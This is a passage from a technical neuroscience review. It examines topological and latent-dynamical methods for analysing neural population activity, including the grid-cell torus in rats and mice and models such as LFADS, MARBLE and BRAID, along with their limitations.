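- Simulated neurons that had the real place fields and followed the rat's real path, but were otherwise independent, reproduced the geometric curves.
- Scrambling each simulated place field into scattered pixels gave too many cavities and three-dimensional holes for a geometric matrix, though still fewer than in a random one. The number of loops did not distinguish scrambled fields from real ones.

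Any ranking of the pairs among N neurons can arise from points in N − 1 dimensions, so "geometric" here means only that the Betti curves resemble those of points scattered in a cube of up to N dimensions. The result therefore does not establish that the hippocampal map is two-dimensional, or what shape it has.

Giusti and colleagues conclude from the wheel and sleep recordings that the hippocampal circuit itself shapes the correlations. In the wheel recordings, though, tuning to time alone could produce geometric structure, because if each cell fires at a preferred time during a run, correlations will fall as the preferred times move apart. The sleep recordings are the better test, but there were only four, lasting from 30 seconds to four minutes. In both conditions, the structure also deteriorated when the team measured correlations over timescales much shorter than a second.

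Rybakken and colleagues object more generally that correlation-based methods may work only if each neuron has a single compact field. Some neurons in their recordings had two preferred headings. Such a neuron correlates with two separate groups and can create a shortcut across a ring. The advantage of starting from correlations is that the analyst doesn't need to compare them with a stimulus or behaviour. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (Bodnia, Basart and colleagues, 2026) applies persistent homology to correlations in brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown in the laboratory.

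### Matching loops across two populations

Two brain areas may each have a loop without encoding the same variable. Yoon, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2025) present a way to match loops across areas in *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations*. The method uses three matrices of dissimilarities between spike trains, one within each area and one between the areas. They build a witness complex from the between-area matrix, in which a group of neurons in one area forms a simplex if a single neuron in the other area fires similarly to all of them. Swapping the two areas gives the same bars, so a long bar describes a loop that both share. Linear algebra then identifies the corresponding loop, or combination of loops, in each area's own barcode.

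The stimulus in a simulated visual system was a striped patch that varied along three circular dimensions: tilt, horizontal position and vertical position. The method matched all three loops to loops in a population of simulated V1 cells. It matched one of these to the single loop in a population tuned to tilt, and correctly found no match in a population tuned to direction of movement, which depends on how position changes over time.

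The test on real data used one mouse, which saw moving stripes in four orientations while a microscope recorded V1 and the anterolateral area, a higher visual area. Each area's activity had two loops, and one pair matched across the areas (p < 0.005). Under the null model, both areas have loops but the loops are aligned at random, which makes the test stricter than shuffling would. But both areas respond to the same stripes, so they would probably share a loop even if neither passed the information to the other.

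### Loops that appear and disappear

Ordinary persistent homology requires a complex that only grows, but the set of active neurons both gains and loses members. Zigzag persistence allows for this by linking each complex to the next through the part they share. When each complex represents one moment, each bar shows how long a hole lasts in time.

In *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli*, Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues (2026) applied zigzag persistence to recordings of several thousand V1 neurons in each of five mice watching videos. For each video frame, they mapped activity across the tissue at ten depths and kept the regions with above-average activity. A loop here is a ring of active tissue around a quieter patch, so it is a feature of the anatomical map, not of the point cloud of population vectors.

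The researchers summarised the loops from each showing of a video as 2,500 numbers and tested whether repeated showings of the same video clustered together. They scored the clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect clustering and about 0 for chance.

| Type of video (one mouse) | Intact data | Frames shuffled | Positions scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.180 |
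| Gaussian | 0.702 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| Waves | 0.619 | −0.005 | 0.028 |

The loops evidently carry information about the video that depends on both timing and position. Across the other four mice, scores on intact data ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. The same numbers were much less useful for identifying the type of video, with 69 percent accuracy in the mouse in the table, where guessing "naturalistic" every time would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Gardinazzi and colleagues did not compare the loops with simpler summaries, such as the average activity in each frame, so it is unclear whether the topology adds anything.

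### Temperature in the taste cortex

Ayhan, Nash and colleagues (2025) compared their method with another in *A Persistent Homology Pipeline for the Analysis of Neural Spike Train Data*. They used recordings of 433 neurons in the gustatory cortex of 16 mice that licked drops of water at 14, 25 or 36°C. For each trial, they measured the Victor–Purpura distance between every pair of simultaneously recorded neurons. This distance is the smallest total for turning one spike train into the other, where adding or deleting a spike counts as 1 and moving a spike counts as q per unit of time. They computed a barcode for each trial from these distances, then assigned the trial the temperature label of the trial whose barcode was closest in bottleneck distance.

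In a simulation, two of five neurons fired together for one stimulus and at different times for the other. Single neurons could not distinguish the stimuli, but the barcodes identified them with 89 percent accuracy. In the mice, the barcodes were more accurate than the average single neuron in 25 of 33 groups of neurons. Of the 20 groups where the difference was statistically significant, the barcodes did better in 14 and the single neurons in six.

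This is a modest gain, and the average neuron is an easy standard to beat. A stronger test would compare against the best neuron, or against an ordinary decoder that uses all the neurons' firing rates. The barcodes also recorded only connected components, because the data had no lasting loops.

The choice of q raises a further doubt, because some of the advantage may come from pooling firing rates across neurons. Ayhan and colleagues used q = 2.005 for this comparison. Above 2, deleting a spike and adding another always adds less to the distance than moving one, so the distance is the number of spikes that do not coincide exactly. If exact coincidences are rare, that is nearly the sum of the two neurons' spike counts. Every neuron then joins the rest through the least active one, and the barcode is little more than a sorted list of spike counts.

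### When a ring is no surprise

If the encoded variable is circular, tuning alone should produce a ring in the population activity, even if the neurons are unconnected. Tuning alone can also produce structure in the correlations between neurons, as it did in Giusti and colleagues' simulated place cells, which fired independently of one another.

The ring that Rybakken and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the method works, but it reveals little about how the circuit produces the heading signal. The same applies to the ring in mouse V1 that Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*. They used stimuli at closely spaced rotation angles and measured distances along the manifold. The stimuli formed a circle, so we would expect a population that responded smoothly to rotation to show a ring.

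A ring is more informative when the circular input is missing, as in the REM sleep recordings that SPUD's developers analysed. For the same reason, the spheres that Singh and colleagues reported with a grey screen would be a more important discovery than a ring found with a rotating stimulus, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

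## The grid-cell torus, from recording to result

Grid cells let researchers look for a manifold whose shape differs from that of the space it maps. As an animal moves across the floor of a box, which has no holes, the population activity of one grid module should trace a torus. Gardner and colleagues found such a torus in rats, and several other groups have since reanalysed their recordings and found both strengths and weaknesses in the result.

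### Recording and sorting the cells

The team used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts with many recording sites, to record 7,671 neurons in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex of three rats. The rats foraged for crumbs in a box 1.5 metres square, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box with high walls.

To sort grid cells into modules, the team made a coarse map of where each cell fired and compared it with shifted copies of itself. The resulting autocorrelogram shows the spacing and orientation of the firing fields but not their position, so cells from one module have similar autocorrelograms. Clustering the autocorrelograms gave six modules: R1, R2 and R3 from one rat, Q1 and Q2 from another, and S1 from the third. The team then set aside cells that also responded strongly to heading, whose joint activity should trace a 3-torus, leaving 65 to 149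 "pure" grid cells per module for the main analysis.

### From spikes to a barcode

Gardner and colleagues processed 27 combinations of module and condition the same way. They replaced each spike with a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds (25 in slow-wave sleep) and took a population vector every 50 milliseconds. For waking data, they dropped moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 centimetres per second. They then kept the 15,000 vectors with the highest average firing rate, or 12.5 minutes of activity.

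Next, they z-scored the rates and projected the vectors onto the first six principal components. There is a mathematical reason to expect six. An idealised grid cell's firing map is the sum of three waves at 120 degrees to one another:

rᵢ(x) = Σₐ cos(kₐ·x − φₐᵢ), for a = 1, 2, 3.

Here x is the animal's position, kₐ gives the direction and frequency of each wave, and φₐᵢ is the phase for cell i. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* works through the one-dimensional version. It expands each cosine into cos φₐᵢ cos(kₐ·x) + sin φₐᵢ sin(kₐ·x), so the activity of the whole module lies along three pairs of axes and follows a ring within each pair. In two dimensions, the three wave vectors sum to zero, so any two of the ring angles determine the third, and the surface is an ordinary torus instead of a 3-torus.

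The data matched this count. Components after the sixth had little relation to the rat's position, and the torus was clearest with six. The theory gives the same number independently, which reduces the usual worry about choosing the number of components that best shows the expected shape.

The 15,000 points were still too many for Ripser. To thin them, the team linked each point to its 1,500 nearest neighbours with strength exp(−d/σ), where d is the cosine distance and σ varies from point to point, as in UMAP. They then repeatedly picked the point with the greatest total link strength to the points not yet picked, until they had 1,200. Unlike farthest-point sampling, this favours dense parts of the cloud and tends to leave out outliers. They recomputed the strengths among the chosen points, took negative logarithms to get distances, and ran Ripser with arithmetic modulo 47, an odd prime,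 so that the result could distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle.

For comparison, they shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and repeated all the steps. They did this 1,000 times and counted a bar from the real data as significant if it was longer than every bar of the same dimension from the shuffled data. Because shifting breaks the timing between cells, passing this test shows that their activity is coordinated, but not that it forms a torus.

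### Positions on the torus

In the open box, all six modules had one lasting component, two long loop bars and one long cavity bar. The same was true on the wagon-wheel track, although the track distorted the cells' hexagonal patterns. Di Sarra and colleagues point out that the track contains circles, which could add loops to the data. But a wheel with two crossing arms has four loops and no cavity, so data shaped like the track would have given a different barcode.

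Gardner and colleagues then used the two loops to assign a pair of angles to each of the 1,200 points. To assign angles at other moments, they found where on the torus each cell tended to fire and averaged these locations, weighting each by the cell's activity at that moment. The two angles changed along directions 60 degrees apart on the floor, as expected for the twisted torus of a hexagonal grid. Nearly every cell fired at a single place on the torus, although it had many firing fields in the box. These findings are more specific evidence for a torus than the barcode, which other shapes can share.

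The team also tested whether a cell's firing depends more closely on torus position or on room position. They decoded torus position from the other cells only, used angles fitted in the other environment, and added noise to match the error in tracking the rat. These precautions avoid the circularity in SPUD's comparison for head-direction cells. Torus position carried more information per spike than room position in five of the six modules in the box and in four on the track. It also predicted held-out data better in five of the six modules in both environments.

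Finer resolution may have helped the torus do better than the room, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The team divided both into 15 × 15 bins. For a module with a grid spacing of 60 centimetres, a torus bin corresponds to about 4 centimetres of floor, compared with 10 for a room bin. In R3, where the spacing is 121 centimetres, the bins are nearly the same size, and the torus still did better.

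Cells also kept roughly the same places on the torus. A cell's preferred location moved by 31.5 degrees on average between the box and the track, compared with 136 degrees when the team matched cells at random. It moved by about 30 degrees between the box and sleep.

The torus appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. S1 had no long loop or cavity bars in either stage, perhaps because it had only 72 cells. R1 lacked the torus only in slow-wave sleep. When the team divided R1's cells into three classes by firing rhythm, only the 69 bursting cells produced a torus on their own. Bursting cells had the strongest torus tuning in every module, so this may well reflect a real difference between cell types, but the team looked for the subgroup only after finding no torus in the full module.

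### From a torus to an attractor network

A continuous attractor network would explain these results. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* describes the usual arrangement, in which neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones, so that activity settles into a stable pattern. For a grid module, modellers place the neurons on a sheet and join its opposite edges to make a torus. Positions on the sheet represent how the neurons are connected, so neighbours on it need not be neighbours in the brain.

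Gardner and colleagues simulated a version that uses inhibition alone. At each time step, the activity sᵢ of neuron i changes by

(1/τ) (−sᵢ + [I + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ + αv cos(θ − θᵢ)]₊).

The constant input I keeps the network active, Wᵢⱼ is the connection from neuron j to neuron i, τ sets how slowly activity changes, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The last term gives extra input to neurons whose preferred direction θᵢ is close to the animal's direction of movement θ, and v is the animal's speed. Each neuron's connections are slightly offset in its preferred direction, so the extra input pushes the activity pattern across the sheet as the animal moves. The network can thus track position by adding up movements, which is called path integration.

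Feedforward models offer another explanation, in which each grid cell builds its pattern from inputs that already carry spatial information, such as those from place cells. If the cells end up with the same spacing and orientation, their population activity forms a torus whether or not they are connected to each other. The torus in the open box is therefore consistent with both explanations.

The sleep results are more informative because a sleeping rat stays in one place, so its position cannot move the activity around the torus. The firing relationships among place cells also change between environments and in sleep, so a torus that depended on place-cell input should change too. But the grid cells kept their relative positions. This is good evidence that a brain circuit maintains the torus internally, though that circuit might lie outside the recorded area and pass its activity to the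 grid cells. Gardner and colleagues accept that feedforward mechanisms may also contribute, and they leave open how the connections are arranged. They did not disturb the activity to see whether it returned to the torus, which would have tested the attractor explanation more directly.

### Tori in mice running in one dimension

Hermansen and colleagues looked for tori in the neural activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Such recordings provide no two-dimensional firing maps for identifying grid cells, so the team had to group cells by their activity alone.

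For each pair of neurons, the team calculated how strongly the two fired together at different time lags, up to a few seconds, and divided the lowest value by the highest. They then clustered neurons that had similar ratios with the rest of the population. Separating the modules matters because each one adds two angles, so three together would trace a six-dimensional torus. Applying UMAP to all 483 grid cells from rat R together produced no recognisable shape.

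In calcium-imaging recordings from one mouse, a group of 211 cells formed a torus both in an open box and on the wheel, and each cell preferred nearly the same place on the torus in both settings. In a second dataset, from mice running along a virtual track, one recording contained three torus-forming groups of only 25, 49 and 65 neurons, and the other 118 recordings yielded 17 more groups. Although the mice only ran straight ahead, the neural activity eventually covered the whole torus, because a straight line across a grid pattern usually winds round the torus at an angle and because the match between torus and track drifted over time.

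Changing the virtual scene affected the match between the torus and the track, but the torus remained. When mice had to run twice as far on the wheel to cover the same virtual distance, the path on the torus grew longer in 14 of 15 groups, which suggests that the cells were partly tracking the mouse's own movement. Lowering the visual contrast disrupted the match until the contrast returned to normal.

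These results extend the finding to another species and to a task with no two-dimensional movement, but the analysis needed different settings for different datasets. Across all the recordings, including some of head-direction cells, the smoothing width ranged from 60 milliseconds to one second, the number of principal components from three to eight, and the final number of points from 600 to 2,200. The virtual-track recordings are more convincing in this respect because they were all analyzed with the same settings.

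### Unrolling the torus into a path

Places one grid spacing apart share the same point on the torus, so a position on the torus does not determine a position in the room. *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces* (Yao and Yoon, 2025) still recovers the animal's path, because the animal moves continuously and the method can count full turns in each of the two angles. If an angle goes from 350 to 10 degrees, the animal could have moved 340 degrees back or 20 degrees forward. The method assumes the shorter step and adds a full turn to the count. Plotting the two running totals against each other gives a path on a plane.

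Yao and Yoon tested this on 111 cells from module R1 in the open box. Over the whole 21-minute session, the reconstructed path had the wrong overall shape, since each miscounted turn shifts everything after it. The 20-second segments were much more accurate, with an average error of 9.5 percent of the segment's size, compared with 23.7 percent when they paired segments with the wrong paths. In a mouse on a virtual track, reconstructed runs were nearly straight, with a median of 98.8 percent of their variance along one axis. This is a weaker test because a straight path could still have the wrong length.

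One module therefore carries enough information to follow short movements. The method uses no position data to reconstruct the path, but Yao and Yoon rotate, stretch and shift each segment to fit the true path before measuring the error. Position data also helped identify the module's cells. An animal would need landmarks or other modules to find its absolute position.

The quality of the reconstruction also depends on the geometry of the torus. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, reanalysed the rat recordings and found evidence that the torus is isometric to physical space, meaning that distances on it match distances on the floor. This can hold only locally, because the mapping from floor to torus repeats with every grid spacing. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* reports that a torus-like surface, fitted using position and speed as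 labels, expands when the animal runs faster. If both results hold, the scale relating the torus to the floor varies with speed.

### Degrees of toroidality

Di Sarra and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no shuffle test with two scores between zero and one. They compare each barcode with an ideal version of itself that keeps the two longest loop bars and the longest cavity bar and shortens the others to the length of the shortest bar in their dimension. Each score is one minus the bottleneck distance between the barcode and its ideal version, after rescaling. The loop score Γ₁ falls when a third loop bar is long, and the cavity score Γ₂ falls when a second cavity bar is long.

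| Module | Grid spacing (cm) | Pure cells | Γ₁, Γ₂ (pure) | All grid cells | Γ₁, Γ₂ (all) | Critical jitter (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, day 2 | 58 | 111 | 0.78, 0.83 | 189 | 0.64, 0.79 | 103 |
| S1 | 59 | 72 | 0.60, 0.34 | 140 | 0.18, 0.29 | – |
| R1, day 1 | 61 | 93 | 0.75, 0.71 | 166 | 0.23, 0.62 | – |
| Q1 | 70 | 94 | 0.74, 0.71 | 97 | 0.81, 0.74 | 179 |
| R2, day 2 | 79 | 152 | 0.74, 0.73 | 172 | 0.85, 0.71 | 428 |
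| R2, day 1 | 85 | 149 | 0.77, 0.81 | 168 | 0.77, 0.89 | 294 |
| Q2 | 99 | 65 | 0.62, 0.64 | 66 | 0.70, 0.64 | 250 |
| R3, day 2 | 105 | 165 | 0.45, 0.56 | 183 | 0.54, 0.80 | – |
| R3, day 1 | 121 | 145 | 0.77, 0.86 | 149 | 0.79, 0.80 | 484 |

S1 and the second day of R3 scored poorly even with pure grid cells, although both had passed the shuffle test. S1 had several loop and cavity bars of similar length, and R3 had a third long loop bar and a fairly short cavity bar. A short cavity bar does not rule out a torus. When Ivshina and colleagues removed a patch from a simulated torus, the cavity bar became short but the cup product still detected the torus. Adding cells tuned to heading nearly doubled the R1 sample from the first day but reduced its loop score from 0.75 to 0.23, so a larger sample does not help if it mixes different kinds of cell.

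The loop score, Γ₁, is also flawed, because a simple ring would get a high score too. The ideal version copies the second-longest loop bar even if that bar is short. For some simulations, di Sarra and colleagues avoid this by making its second bar as long as the first.

They also recomputed the scores for random subsets of each module's cells. In R3, which has wide spacing, the scores stayed low up to about 50 cells and then rose steeply. In R1, which has narrow spacing, they rose slowly, and R2 was in between. Modules with narrow spacing therefore needed more cells to reach the same score. Kang and colleagues had predicted the opposite from simulations, since a narrower pattern repeats more often in the same box.

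### Oscillations and the most active moments

The last column of the table gives the size of random shift in spike times at which the torus breaks down. The hexagonal firing maps persist despite these shifts because the rats moved at only about 15 centimetres per second, so a 300-millisecond shift misplaces a spike by less than 5 centimetres. But that shift is much longer than the 50-millisecond smoothing window, so spikes that occurred together no longer fall in the same population vector.

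Di Sarra and colleagues suspected that brain rhythms coordinate this firing, because the critical shifts are similar to the periods of two rhythms in the recordings, theta (about 8 cycles per second) and eta (about 4). They simulated 75 cells that fired independently at random, with rates that depended on the rat's position. When they multiplied all the rates by a shared oscillation, the barcodes closely resembled the real ones. The torus appeared even when they displaced the firing fields by 10 percent of the grid spacing. Without the oscillation, the loop score was usually low, and the cavity tended to appear only as the loops disappeared.

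The average score hardly depended on the oscillation's frequency, although results varied least from run to run near the eta and theta rhythms. The most important factor seems to be that the cells become active together. In the real data, a higher ratio of eta to theta power went with a larger critical shift, but this correlation is based on only six recordings from two rats.

Part of the explanation is that the analysis kept only the 15,000 most active moments. In simulated cells without an oscillation, these are often moments when many cells happen to fire extra spikes, which adds noise. With an oscillation, the most active moments mostly fall at its peaks, when firing rates are high and the pattern is clearer. Choosing moments at random raised the scores in simulations without oscillations but sharply lowered them in the real data. The published torus therefore describes the module's active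 moments. Its absence at other times may only mean that too few cells were firing to show it.

Because these simulated cells have no connections to one another, di Sarra and colleagues argue that their results fit feedforward models better than path-integrating attractor networks. This weakens any argument for an attractor based on the open-box torus alone. The model does not explain the torus in sleep, because its simulated rates depend on the rat's position and a rat that stays still would not produce a torus. They analysed only the open-box recordings and limit their conclusions to them.

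### A torus from a ring of connections

Even if an attractor network produces the torus, its connections need not be arranged in a torus. Benas and colleagues simulated 100 grid cells that learned their firing patterns from 225 place-like inputs. They connected the grid cells to one another in a torus, a ring or an open line, or left them unconnected, and ran each version 100 times.

All three kinds of connection gave the cells a common spacing and orientation. The population activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 82 runs with ring connections and 76 with torus connections. Without connections, the cells' patterns did not align and their activity did not form a torus. Di Sarra and colleagues got a torus from unconnected cells only because they gave all the cells aligned patterns from the start. So a torus in the open box is evidence that the cells' patterns are aligned, and connections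 are one way to align them.

The analysis revealed more about the connections when each point represented a neuron instead of a position in the box. With ring connections, the cells formed a ring in 86 of the 100 runs, and with line connections they formed a shape without holes in 97. With torus connections, the analysis found both loops in most runs but the cavity in only 27, probably because 100 cells are too few. The same approach could in principle help distinguish these circuits in real recordings, but Benas and colleagues used averaged firing maps from simulations, which are much cleaner than real recordings.

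The model does not explain the sleep results either. Its second dimension comes from the spatial inputs, so without them the activity of a ring-connected network should form only a ring. The inputs might drive the network during sleep if place cells replayed earlier routes, but the replay would have to cover the whole torus and preserve the cells' relative positions. Benas and colleagues did not simulate sleep, so it is still unknown whether a ring-connected network could maintain the torus during sleep.

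## Fitting latent dynamical models

Shuffling the order of the population vectors in a recording would not change its participation ratio, neighbour graph or barcode, because these depend only on which vectors occurred. A ring-shaped cloud could therefore come from activity that circles steadily in one direction or from activity that drifts at random. The shape of a cloud also does not show whether the circuit would return to it after a disturbance. Of the methods described so far, only MIND uses the order of the time bins to measure distance. Latent dynamical models use that order to estimate the rule by which activity moves from one state to the next.

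Using the order of the time bins also helps with noise. A single short bin contains too few spikes to reveal much. Averaging over repeated trials gives cleaner rates but removes what was particular to each trial. A model of how the state changes over time can instead combine evidence from many bins of the same trial.

Most of these models are variations on three equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + noise

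r(t) = exp(Cx(t) + d)

y(t) ~ Poisson(r(t))

The latent state x(t) changes according to the rule f, and u(t) is input from outside the recorded population. The vector r(t) holds each neuron's expected spike count, and the observed counts y(t) vary randomly around it. The analyst observes only y and must estimate f, C, d, the latent states and often the inputs.

The exponential keeps the rates positive and can also account for much of the curvature that makes the linear dimension so large. If the latent state is the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, each neuron can have the bell-shaped tuning curve exp(κ cos(θ − θᵢ)). Two latent dimensions are then enough however narrow the curves are, whereas PCA on the rates needs more axes as the curves narrow.

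Without noise or input, each state has only one future. If two paths pass through the same latent position and then diverge, the model can account for this with either an extra latent dimension that keeps them separate or an input that pushes them apart. Both explanations may fit the spikes equally well, and several of the failures described below come from this ambiguity.

### Smooth, linear and switching models

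Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2008, has no rule f. In the notation of Kong and colleagues, the population vector is Cx + d plus Gaussian noise, and the only constraint on x is that it changes smoothly. Each latent dimension follows its own Gaussian process over time, usually with a correlation of exp(−(t − s)²/2τ²) between times s and t. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the correlation is 0.61 between moments 100 milliseconds apart and 0.01 at 300 milliseconds. This Gaussian-process assumption gives a path and its time reversal the same probability. GPFA can still find a rotation in the data, but it doesn't predict where activity would go from a state that the recording never visited. Gaussian noise also suits spike counts poorly, and later versions replace it with Poisson noise.

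A linear dynamical system follows the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise. The eigenvalues of A determine how fast each pattern of activity decays. With 10-millisecond bins, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 95 milliseconds, and 0.99 gives about one second. Linear models are easy to fit and analyse, but they cannot describe a circuit with separate memories, because if a linear rule has two fixed points (states it leaves unchanged), every point on the line through them is also fixed. If a linear rule had a ring of fixed points, every point in the ring's plane would be fixed too, including the middle, where activity in a ring attractor should not stay.

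Switching linear systems get around this by using several linear rules, called modes. In the recurrent version, which Linderman and colleagues introduced in 2017, the probability of each mode depends on the current latent state, so each mode can apply in its own region of the latent space. To model a one-bit memory, one mode can pull the state towards 0 and another towards 1, with a boundary halfway between them. The analyst has to choose the number of modes. A smooth ring attractor needs many modes, since each one covers only a short, nearly straight piece of the ring.

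### LFADS

Latent factor analysis via dynamical systems (LFADS) uses a recurrent neural network as the rule, which allows a wide range of nonlinear dynamics. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, describe how the model processes one trial:

1. An encoder network reads the trial's spike counts forwards and backwards and outputs a mean and variance for the starting state g(0). The model draws g(0) from that Gaussian distribution.
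2. At each time step, a second network, the controller, receives the encoded spikes and the model's previous output. It outputs a mean and variance for the inferred input u(t), which the model again draws at random.
3. The generator network updates its state, g(t) = RNN(g(t−1), u(t)).
4. A weighted sum of the generator's units gives a small number of factors. The exponential of a weighted sum of the factors gives each neuron's rate.

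Training maximises the log-probability of the observed spikes under these Poisson rates, minus a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the distributions that the encoder and controller produce for a trial from fixed priors centred on zero. For an input with a standard Gaussian prior, moving the mean to 2 without changing the variance adds 2 to the penalty. A single pulse of that size therefore adds little, but an input of 2 in every 5-millisecond bin of an 800-millisecond trial adds 320. The penalty thus favours fits in which the controller supplies input only when the generator cannot reproduce the activity by itself.

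A flexible network could also score well by copying each neuron's spikes to its output. Recent versions prevent this with coordinated dropout. *BrainWideBench* (2026) explains that this method corrupts a random subset of the input entries and scores the reconstruction only on those entries.

The best-known test of LFADS used recordings of 202 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey that made 2,296 straight and curved reaches of 108 types. Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders*, trained LFADS on the spikes alone. A linear decoder fitted to the inferred rates explained 90 percent of the variance in hand velocity, compared with 69 percent for GPFA, 66 percent for smoothed spikes and 34 percent for raw counts. LFADS with only 25 neurons (for horizontal velocity) or 50 (for vertical) did better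 than the other methods with all 202. Its factors also predicted the spikes of neurons left out of training better than GPFA's did.

This is strong evidence that LFADS recovers single-trial firing rates well, but weaker evidence that the generator has learned the rule governing the brain's dynamics, because a model can estimate rates accurately without learning such a rule. Kong and colleagues describe the Neural Data Transformer, which reconstructs masked spikes from the rest of the recording without recurrence and runs faster than LFADS.

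### Comparing flows with MARBLE

Recurrent networks fitted to different animals will have different units and coordinates, so an analyst cannot compare them unit by unit. MARBLE (Gosztolai et al., 2025) instead compares how the population state moves over the manifold. It treats each step from one state to the next as an arrow attached to a point in the cloud of states. The arrows around a point form a local flow field, which shows, for instance, whether nearby states converge on the point or move past it.

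A neural network then converts each local flow field to a short list of numbers. It is trained by contrastive learning, which places similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Kong and colleagues explain that MARBLE makes the result insensitive to local rotations, so that it reflects movement along the manifold rather than which neurons the experimenter recorded. Each recording becomes a collection of these lists, which the analyst can compare between animals or between trained networks.

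MARBLE computes its flow vectors from the observed activity, so it does not separate the circuit's own dynamics from the effects of input. Two unconnected populations that follow the same moving stimulus could have similar flow fields. Computing the vectors also requires clean estimates of the state, because noise in two successive time bins can easily exceed the change in state between them.

### Separating measured inputs from internal dynamics

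Suppose a population has no memory and follows a target that swings from side to side once per second. A model without inputs must contain an oscillator to reproduce this activity, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the circuit generates the rhythm. A model that receives the target's position can explain the same data with dynamics in which activity decays to rest without input.

Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025), in *BRAID*, build on this idea with two recurrent networks. The first updates its estimate of the latent state from each new population vector and each measured input. The second takes that estimate and carries it several steps forward by the rule

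x(k+1) = A(x(k)) + K(u(k)),

where A describes the internal dynamics and K the effect of the input u. The second network receives the inputs during those steps but no new spikes. Training minimises the errors of forecasts at several distances into the future. Forecasting matters because a one-step prediction can rely on the latest spikes, which already reflect both the internal dynamics and the input. A longer forecast has to get the rule itself roughly right.

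BRAID also learns in stages, first fitting the latent dimensions that predict behaviour and then adding others for the remaining neural activity. The first stage can capture behaviour that the recorded neurons do not encode, because a target's position can predict a reach whatever those neurons are doing. To exclude such behaviour, an optional preliminary step predicts behaviour from the neural activity alone and uses that prediction in place of the measured behaviour.

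In simulations, BRAID recovered the known nonlinear rules. In recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey making a sequence of reaches, including the sensory stimuli improved forecasts of both neural activity and behaviour. Better forecasts alone do not show that the internal rule is correct, since an informative input would help almost any model. BRAID also accounts only for measured inputs, and most of a cortical area's input comes from neurons outside the recording.

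### Good reconstruction with false features

LFADS is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses data to a few random latent variables and reconstructs the data from them. In *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data*, Wang, Tsin and Engel (2023) tested whether a VAE that reconstructs data well also has a faithful latent space. They drew points from three Gaussian clusters in 31 dimensions, modelled on recordings from waking, REM sleep and slow-wave sleep. They then trained 288 VAEs with different settings on these points.

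None of the 288 models separated the three clusters well. Held-out error kept falling during training, but in one example the smooth clusters gradually broke up into streaks. Across the models, held-out error had almost no correlation (0.10) with cluster separation. Models with lower error had more distorted clusters and differed more from one another. Using three or four latent dimensions did not help, and UMAP plots of those spaces showed more clusters than the data contained.

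Reconstruction requires only that different data points have different codes. Similar points need not have similar codes, because a flexible decoder can map almost any arrangement of codes back to the data. The network can also use part of its latent space to record the noise in each point.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the VAE to predict the next time point instead of the current one. Noise in the current point does not help predict the next, so training does not reward the model for encoding it. They then selected the trained models whose consecutive latent points lay close together relative to the size of the whole latent cloud. The two changes gave more faithful results on simulated data and on recordings from mouse visual cortex. But selecting for smoothness could favour models that hide real jumps, such as a sudden awakening. Other remedies, including pi-VAE and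 CEBRA, use measured variables such as position.

These tests used plain VAEs, which treat each time point separately. LFADS uses its generator to link the time points within a trial, which should prevent some of the tangles, but it can produce false features in other ways.

### Testing the recovered dynamics

Testing whether a model has recovered the correct dynamics requires data from a system whose dynamics are known. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) used chaotic systems of three or ten dimensions to generate spikes from 10 or 100 simulated neurons. Such systems are demanding tests, but they typically receive little or no input and do not perform a task. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, therefore trained artificial networks on five tasks and generated spikes from the networks'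 units. They released an earlier version in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.

The simplest task is a three-bit memory. The network receives positive and negative pulses on three channels and has to remember the sign of the last pulse on each. Trained networks have a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible memories, arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points along the edges.

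Versteeg and colleagues first fitted 35 models to these spikes and gave them the true inputs. The models had between 2 and 64 latent dimensions, with five models of each size. The smallest models could not reproduce the firing rates. The larger ones reproduced them well but added latent activity that had no counterpart in the true network. This extra activity need not worsen the fit, because the readout may not depend on it. If a neuron's rate depends only on x₁ and x₂, for example, x₃ can take any value without changing that rate.

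Cycle-consistency can check for this problem without knowledge of the true system. It measures how well one can reconstruct the model's latent state from its predicted rates, and it is low when latent activity does not affect those rates. On the memory task, it closely matched a direct comparison with the true latent states. But a high score does not rule out invented features, because they may change the rates slightly.

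Selecting the model with the best reconstruction can make the interpretation worse. In another task, the artificial network stored a stimulus by shifting the timing of an oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues increased the number of latent dimensions in LFADS, the share of firing-rate variance it captured rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of its latent activity that the true states could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. In the fitted model, the network wrongly appeared to store the stimulus in average firing rates.

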